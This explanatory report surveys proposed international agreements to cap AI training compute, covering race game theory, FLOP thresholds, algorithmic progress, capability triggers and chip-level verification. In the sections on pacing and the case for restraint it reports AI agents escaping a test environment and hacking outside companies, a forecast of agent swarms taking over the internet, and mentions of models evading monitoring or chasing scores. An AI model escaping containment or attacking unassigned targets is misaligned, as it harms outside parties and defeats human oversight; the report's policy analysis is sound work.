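# Agreements to limit AI training compute: design, verification and linkage to other security disputes

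## What is a compute-restraint agreement, and why limit compute?

A compute-restraint agreement is an agreement between states to cap the computing power ("compute") used to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, or the chips available for training them. No such agreement is in force, but research and advocacy groups have written detailed drafts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals. Under most of these proposals, as in arms control, the parties agree on a limit, declare what they hold and let others check.

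A compute-restraint agreement limits the computing power used to train AI models. Inspectors can count chips before training starts, but to ban dangerous abilities directly, states would have to know what a model can do before its developer has finished building it.

### How training uses compute

Most current AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the main phase, pre-training, a computer feeds the network text, compares its prediction of the next word fragment with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. This repeats over trillions of fragments. In post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples, people's ratings of its answers, and practice problems, where success reinforces the steps that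 led to it. Inference is running the finished model with its weights fixed.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes post-training as typically taking far less compute than pre-training, though developers have since put much more compute into it. A finished model needs very little compute to produce a single answer, but popular products give billions of answers, so most AI compute goes to inference, which is the running of finished models. Amazon's cloud division once said that inference made up 90% of its own workload. Because the same chips can do both jobs, a limit on training needs some way to tell whether chips are being used for training or inference.

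Engineers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single sum or product of two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, and FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. A standard estimate for pre-training is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments

because each fragment costs about two operations per weight for the prediction and four for the correction. A network with 400 billion weights and 13 trillion fragments of training text needs about 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

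Hardware capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. The Nvidia H100 is a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they run well below peak speed. At 40% of peak, one H100 would need about 2,500 years for the run just described, and ten thousand would need 90 days. A large model does not fit in a single chip's memory, and the chips must exchange corrections after every step, so developers pack them into data centres with very fast links. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Frontier models, the most capable of their day, typically take tens of thousands of chips. Sastry and colleagues reported that the training compute of notable models had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

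### Why chips are easier to control than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for governing AI through compute. Outsiders can detect it, because a large cluster needs a big building, cooling and a lot of power. Owners can withhold it, because anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent time on it, and capacity used by one person isn't available to another. Regulators can measure it by counting chips and operations per second. Finally, very few firms can make the chips.

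Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control than compute. Anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Thieves can steal a trained model's weights, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Sastry and colleagues therefore thought rules on the use of AI would not be enough by themselves. Some of the dangers could also arise inside a company before it releases anything.

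The AI chip supply chain depends on a few companies. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies data to AI chips at the speed they need. TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging, known as CoWoS, that joins memory and processor in one unit. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that with so few plants, the parties to an agreement could track every new chip from the factory or, as a last resort, stop production.

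The chip supply chain can become less concentrated, though. Huawei has put a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip into its phones, and some engineers think that other kinds of lithography could produce high-end chips, though less efficiently. Control of the supply chain is a shared tool for enforcing an agreement, but because none of the firms at its most concentrated stages is Chinese, it also gives the United States and its allies an advantage over China, one of the likely parties.

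Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. Some specialised models need little of it and could still do serious harm, and better algorithms can produce more capable models on the same chips. It is therefore hard to decide where to set the limit and to predict how long it would remain useful.

### Two versions of the strategic problem

Suppose that two rival states would both rather hold back than race. Each may still race, for fear of being the only one to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled this for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant fields. Each state either pauses or races. In the model a pause removes the risk of losing control of the system, while a state that races and wins runs a 15% risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is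 worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Loss of control costs both states C, whichever of them caused it. If s is a state's own chance of avoiding catastrophe should it win, and r is its rival's, the state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The table shows one state's payoff when two evenly matched states compete in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1). Technological uncertainty is set low, so a racer beats a pausing rival 82% of the time. The first figure in each cell is for C = 1, where a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, and the second is for C = 4.

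| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.06 / −0.31 |
| **State races** | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.28 / −0.18 |

With C = 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.57 rather than 0.50 if the rival holds back, and 0.28 rather than 0.06 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With C = 4, a state whose rival holds back gets 0.50 by also holding back and only 0.20 by racing, so racing makes sense only for a state that expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes, mutual restraint and mutual racing. With these settings, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma at a C of about 1.6, and above about 8.9 a state does better by holding back even if its rival races.

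The two games require different agreements. In a trust dilemma, each party mainly needs assurance that the other is complying, which good inspection might provide. In a prisoner's dilemma, a party gains by cheating even if it is certain that its rival is complying, so the agreement has to change the payoffs by penalizing breaches or offering rewards on some other issue.

Scholars disagree about which game states are playing because they make different assumptions about how leaders weigh defeat by a rival against loss of control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models security as a state's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. On that assumption, a state that slows down alone falls behind immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI comes later, so every state cuts safety to the minimum. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman treat loss of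 control as at least as bad as a rival's decisive military advantage, and conclude that states face a trust dilemma. They also warn that where leaders believe their state's survival is at stake, no realistic commitment between states will be large enough to change the relative payoffs. This warning matters for any attempt to tie compute limits to other disputes.

The premise that both sides prefer mutual restraint can be false. In the laboratory game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who race do better than two who play safe, unless the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%. Below that level the players face no dilemma, because both prefer racing to mutual restraint.

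Unequal rivals may also differ in when they are willing to hold back. If the leader would win an even race nine times in ten, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that it holds back once C exceeds about 1, while the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. Between those values, a leader that holds back faces a rival that still has an incentive to race. These figures illustrate the problem but are a poor guide to its size, because the model has two players and a single move and assumes that a pause makes AI entirely safe.

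### From a pause to "pacing"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed it. Later that year Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil turned the idea into a draft treaty with a global compute cap, reviewed yearly, and an international agency that could lift the cap if there was compelling evidence that people could build human-level AI safely.

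AI companies took up the idea in the summer of 2026. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. A week later employees of the leading companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose July version had 1,171 signatures. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026)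 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. Some signers had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a planned approach better than a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

On 4 September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), urged the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework at once. Later that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026):

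1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

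The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, for the third step, Amodei would start with narrow deals, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on AI that builds better AI. Amodei would keep chip controls on China and widen the American lead first, to leave more room for bargaining.

Neither the employees nor Amodei asked for a compute cap. A cap is one possible way to set a pace, but Amodei concedes in his essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable", as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

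### The case for restraint

Supporters mainly want more time for safety research. Amodei thinks that the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about deception or cyberattacks from the weak models of that year. They can learn much more from current models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The main evidence of that risk is the July break-out, in which capable agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. The incident did little damage, and Amodei's forecast that a similar swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is an extrapolation.

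Winning the race to superintelligence may also bring less security than racers expect. Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that a winner would still have to stop everyone else from reaching it, and that governments that saw a rival about to reach it would have strong reasons to seize or destroy the capability. An agreement could let the racers stop before that point.

Preparing may be worthwhile even if the danger proves smaller. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, concluded in August 2026 that the risks of automated AI research were uncertain but serious enough to justify groundwork. Without that groundwork, a frightened public might demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

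### The case against it

Slowing AI would delay its benefits, which the Institute for Progress says include faster economic growth and new cures. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, also feels the harm of delay. Investors have a lot of money at stake in continued progress, and Axios ties roughly 40% of the stock market to AI. A cap on training would reduce the lost benefits by letting existing models spread, but discoveries that need a better model would still be delayed.

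Whoever enforces the limit also gains power. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are and something about what they compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could threaten privacy, leak commercial and strategic secrets, and centralise control, so they would exempt small-scale computing. Licences can also shield large companies from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is ahead in the race it wants to slow. A treaty body would meet that objection by giving the power to governments, but they can misuse it too.

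The most influential objection in Washington is that limiting compute could erode the US lead over China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a substantial advantage in compute and should avoid squandering it. An American Enterprise Institute commentary that Roussel and colleagues quote predicted that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a strong argument against a unilateral pause. It is weaker against a mutual limit, which would hold China back too, although an equal cap would still require the side with more chips to give up more. If one side cheated undetected, the limit would restrain only the other, so the size of the risk depends on how soon the other side would notice.

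## Where should the limit be set, and how long would it hold its meaning?

Negotiators would first have to choose what to count. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most international proposals since 2023 count the total FLOP in a training run. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, so a threshold works as a first filter for risky models. But total FLOP is hard to observe from outside, because an inspector who knows how many chips a building holds still has to find out how long they were used to train one model.

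A cap on new training runs also does not restrict existing models. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. That count comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. The draft sets a separate, lower cap on post-training, so people could keep using existing models but could not make large improvements to them.

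A cap on a cluster's speed, in FLOP per second, slows large training runs. Inspectors can check it by counting chips, without knowing what the chips compute. But a data centre that only runs finished models also needs speed, so the cap limits harmless uses along with training.

Scher and colleagues decide which clusters need monitoring by counting chips. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, but larger clusters would have to be in declared sites within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Chips would count as one cluster if they share a site, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second or work together on a job. Because the allowance is in H100-equivalents, a faster chip uses up more of it.

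Governments could also cap chip production. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a cap. One of them, the Scher draft, would let the United States and China limit yearly output to replacements for ageing chips and modest growth. Existing chips would keep working for several years, so the cap would take effect slowly. It is meant to prevent stockpiles that would shorten breakout time, the time a party needs to finish a prohibited training run after it stops complying.

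### The published thresholds

Four of the eight proposals give numbers. They are the Scher draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's list and converts cluster speeds to H100-equivalents. Oversight means monitoring in the Scher draft and licensing in Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals.

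| Proposal | Oversight of runs above | Ban on runs above | Oversight of clusters above | Ban on clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 16 H100-equivalents | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 100 H100-equivalents | 10,000 H100-equivalents |
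| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |

The bans' thresholds differ a thousandfold mainly because the bans serve different purposes. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low, so they set theirs a little below the state of the art of August 2025. By then, DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The gap is also meant to allow for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have.

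A ban at 10^27 FLOP would leave most current development legal. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Under a ban that high, most of the restriction would come from the licences that start at 10^25 FLOP, and the outcome would depend on what the licensing body demanded.

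Proposed limits have also changed as the technology advanced. Scholefield and colleagues list earlier proposals at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Miotti co-wrote the 2023 treaty draft that starts regulation at 10^21 FLOP and the 2025 plan that starts it at 10^25, a threshold ten thousand times higher.

Domestic laws have also used high thresholds, but to trigger duties rather than bans. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, now thinks 10^26 misses some strong models, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, although McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

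### What the numbers mean in hardware

In symbols, the standard estimate for pre-training compute is C ≈ 6ND, with N for weights and D for word fragments, or tokens. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, N counts the weights in use. A model with 20 billion weights and 8 trillion tokens takes

6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) ≈ 9.6 × 10^23 FLOP

which is just inside the Scher limit. A model with one billion weights reaches the monitoring threshold of 10^22 after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

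A training run's duration is its total FLOP divided by the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of peak speed that the run achieves. The table assumes H100s with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, of which the run achieves 40%.

| Cluster | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
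| 1,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

The top row shows the reason for the 16-chip rule. Somebody with the largest cluster that escapes monitoring could reach 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, but would need about five years to reach the ban at 10^24. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that chips run at 50% of peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The draft counts 8-bit operations in full, so a developer who uses them can train faster but can't perform more operations in total. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would pass the 16-chip threshold by accident. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that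 size to that of a well-funded university lab.

A thousand hidden H100s could exceed the banned level of training compute in a month. Enforcing the ban therefore depends on finding sites far smaller than the data centres companies use for frontier models.

The table also shows that two proposals with the same ban at 10^27 FLOP can differ in strictness because they cap computing speed differently. At Aguirre's maximum speed of 100,000 H100-equivalents, a developer could reach 10^27 FLOP in 290 days. At the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path*, it would take eight years, and a one-year run would reach only about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. For most purposes, the speed cap in that plan is therefore a tighter limit than the ban.

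### Better algorithms

A fixed number of FLOP buys more ability each year. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimate Scher and colleagues adopt, found that the compute needed for a given level of ability had fallen about threefold a year. If the yearly gain is a factor g, a cap that starts at T must fall to T/g^t after t years to keep the permitted ability constant. For a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP, this gives:

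| Yearly gain | Equivalent cap after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time to fall to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.7 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 11.4 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 | 10^21 | 10^19 | 2 years |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a training run of 10^22 FLOP would in 4.2 years produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 FLOP today. Sixteen H100s can complete a 10^22 FLOP run in 18 days. The chip allowance would have to shrink at the same threefold rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to one in two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, and Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

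Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. An international body that tracked only the average rate of progress would have had little warning.

Measurements from 2026 suggest that threefold may now be too low. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, a 33-fold gain, or five- to sixfold a year. The model is tiny, but developers have used at least one of the contest's methods, the Muon optimiser, in large models. Part of the gain comes from code that gets more computation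 out of the same chips, which weakens a cap on chips but not a cap on FLOP.

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of its code after pre-training. The measure is log-perplexity, or pre-training loss, which is lower when a model predicts better. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

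The sevenfold change is a poor guide to g, because loss falls both when developers spend more compute and when they use it better. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation. gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the jump is a one-time catch-up and the steep line should soon flatten. The data are also open to doubt, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between models and the test sample is small. McCandlish's figures are more direct evidence of algorithmic progress, since Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with runs below 10^26 FLOP, but they come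 from one company.

### Gains after pre-training

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model practises on problems, can greatly raise ability without any change in pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports comparisons published by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, of models' pre-training loss with their scores on an index that combines many capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 and o3 had 0.902, but GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scored only 137.

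A FLOP cap can cover these gains if it counts the right operations. Scholefield and colleagues found disagreement about whether a threshold should include post-training and inference. The Scher draft counts reinforcement learning as training, which matters more as developers put more compute into it. A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that xAI used almost as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for Grok 4. If that is right, a treaty that counted only pre-training would miss nearly half of the model's training compute. The draft's post-training cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to each run separately, so a developer could exceed it in total through a long series of permitted runs on the same model. To prevent this, inspectors, who must approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, would also have to refuse such a series.

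A finished model also often gives better answers when it uses more computation at inference, by writing out long reasoning or trying several solutions, and no limit on training restricts this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, starting at about the time developers introduced reasoning models. On the fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, models had only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers increased both reinforcement learning and inference in those months, so the data do not separate their effects. Caps on cluster speed or chip production do restrain inference, but they also restrain useful services.

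Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one by training the small model to reproduce the large model's answers. The 6ND estimate covers only the small model's own training, so training a model with 20 billion weights on a trillion tokens of such answers counts as 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, even if the large model took 10^26. The small model will usually fall short of the large one, but under a ban at 10^24 it could still be better than anything a developer could train from scratch. Scher and colleagues would restrict runs above 10^22 to techniques on an approved list, so inspectors could refuse distillation from a strong model in those runs, but smaller runs would not need approval.

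Developers might also spread a run over many sites. A hundred groups of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if slow connections caused no delay. In practice they would cause some, though better methods for training over slow links would reduce it. The draft treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster wherever they are, so such a run would be illegal. To enforce the rule, however, the parties would have to find sites with as few as two servers each.

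### Lowering the cap on a schedule

If the erosion were steady, the parties could agree to lower the cap by a fixed factor every year. Most drafts instead call for periodic reviews, such as the yearly review in Miotti and Wasil's 2023 treaty draft. Scholefield and colleagues report that Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, would revise the threshold as often as every couple of months.

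A schedule depends on a forecast of g. Suppose the parties plan for a threefold gain each year. If the real gain is tenfold, the cap lets effective compute grow more than threefold a year. If it is only 1.5-fold, the permitted models get weaker every year, and the parties will come under pressure to abandon the schedule. Models that developers trained legally under an earlier, higher cap also remain after each cut.

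Even an accurate schedule for lowering the cap works only for a limited time. If training efficiency triples each year and the cap falls to match, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP reaches 10^22 in 4.2 years, while one that starts at 10^27 takes 10.5 years. The stricter cap limits developers to weaker models throughout, but it sooner reaches a level that a small lab has enough compute to exceed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the threshold falls, while tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should remain effective for longer.

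The parties would also need a way to agree on each change. In the Scher draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, left the decision to a majority of a 15-member council. A veto may make the treaty easier for the two powers to accept, but it also lets either of them keep the cap where it is while algorithms improve.

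### Restricting research

In their draft, Scher and colleagues would try to slow the erosion by restricting research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on distributed training, AI chip design and chip fabrication. Governments would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. If such rules cut the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed to match a training run at a 10^24 cap would take 11.4 years to fall to 10^22, almost three times as long as at the threefold rate.

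The paper concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that there is no other way to keep a compute limit effective. It argues that restrictions are feasible because the field is small, and estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Under the draft agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

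American law offers a precedent for secrecy in science. Since 1946 it has treated information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a publication from printing an account of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. AI research would be harder to contain than nuclear secrets, because much of the relevant knowledge is already public or held by private companies. Scher and colleagues also admit that a few people with ordinary computers could work on new kinds of AI unnoticed.

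The more serious difficulty is that AI systems have begun to do the research. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an already highly optimised program about 1% faster and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster, while older models made no real progress. These gains are modest, but OpenAI says that AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models and thinks an avalanche of advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. If a permitted model on a declared chip can discover better algorithms, interviews with researchers will not stop algorithmic progress from eroding the limit. Inspectors would have to monitor what models do as well as what developers train. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that controls on inference would be more invasive. Existing models did not obviously seem capable of such research then, so the case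 for relying on research restrictions was stronger than it is now.

### Capability triggers

The parties could instead tie the limit to what models can do, and stop or slow development when a model reaches an agreed level of ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer such a limit in principle, but chose compute because a model's abilities are hard to predict before training.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes common limits based on pre-training loss, which developers can follow during development, and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. At the rate of decline since February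 2026, a developer would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

A loss limit would account for better pre-training algorithms, which a FLOP cap does not, but it would not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) makes this objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and the scores above support it, since a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. A loss limit could also lead developers to shift effort into reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. Loss figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company trains and tests on its own data. Microsoft's AI chief raised that problem, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki concedes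 it and has not proposed a first limit or a date.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of their ability to evade monitoring, and outside auditors inside the companies. Developers would also wait a while before using a new model to build its successor. This approach covers more of the ways models improve, but it requires access that rival states may refuse each other.

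Tests of finished models are also losing precision. METR estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not determine the upper limit of its ability. If a treaty had set the trigger at 24 hours, both sides in a dispute over whether the model had reached it could have cited this result. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

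A high score may also leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous, because a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal by the researcher Luca Righetti for tests that would settle this, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with AI help could build a weapon. Such a trial would give stronger evidence than a benchmark but take much longer.

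Under the Scher draft, a technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and lower the compute thresholds if models in that range had become more capable. The parties would not need to forecast g, but they would learn of a jump in capability only after somebody had trained the model. If the training run used more than 10^22 FLOP, the model would be in a monitored facility, where inspectors could order a pause, but the developer would not have had to report a smaller run.

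## How could inspectors check declared data centres?

To enforce a compute limit, inspectors have to find out whether any declared chip was used in a prohibited training run. They cannot read everything on the machines, because the operator's files include trade secrets, customers' data and sometimes military work. Most verification designs are therefore meant to give inspectors enough evidence to reach a verdict and as little else as possible. These designs cover only declared compute, so they would not detect a hidden data centre.

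### Shavit's scheme

Many later designs develop ideas from Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. Shavit's checks use the weights that a chip holds in its memory during training:

1. The operator declares its chips, and inspectors compare the list with supply-chain records.
2. At random moments, firmware (software built into the chip) copies the weights in the chip's memory and stores a hash of them. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.
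3. The operator keeps the copied weights and a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. The operator produces a transcript to match each hash, and inspectors test whether training according to that transcript would have led to those weights. If so, the transcript shows how much compute the run used.

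The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just before each copy.

Inspectors do not need to examine every chip, since a large run uses many chips and they need to catch only one. Suppose a run needs H FLOP within T days, the operator has C chips that each perform R FLOP a day, and each chip makes f copies a day on average. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

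q = H / (R × T × C) × (1 − e^(−fT))

The first factor is the share of the chips that the run needs, and the second is the chance that such a chip has made at least one copy. After n inspections, the chance that inspectors have caught the run is 1 − (1 − q)^n.

The Scher draft sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. An operator with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of that size in 30 days using 386 chips at full speed, or 0.39% of its stock. With one copy per chip every ten days on average, 95% of those 386 chips would hold evidence by the end. That is about 0.37% of all the operator's chips (q), so inspectors would need about 630 inspections a month for a 90% chance of success.

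Shavit also estimated the staff needed for worldwide inspection, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year, or 232 inspectors if each examines a thousand chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had 280 active inspectors in 2021. A lower limit requires more inspectors because smaller runs use fewer chips. At 10^24 FLOP, the same assumptions give about 2,300. Even then, Shavit claims detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, because a copy from the permitted first part of a run doesn't show that the run exceeded the limit.

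The scheme relies on security features that many older chips lack. The firmware comes from the chip maker, which may be a company in a rival state, and it has to find the weights in memory, which different programs arrange differently. Shavit also knew of no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so would exempt some chips at first.

### Six layers of evidence

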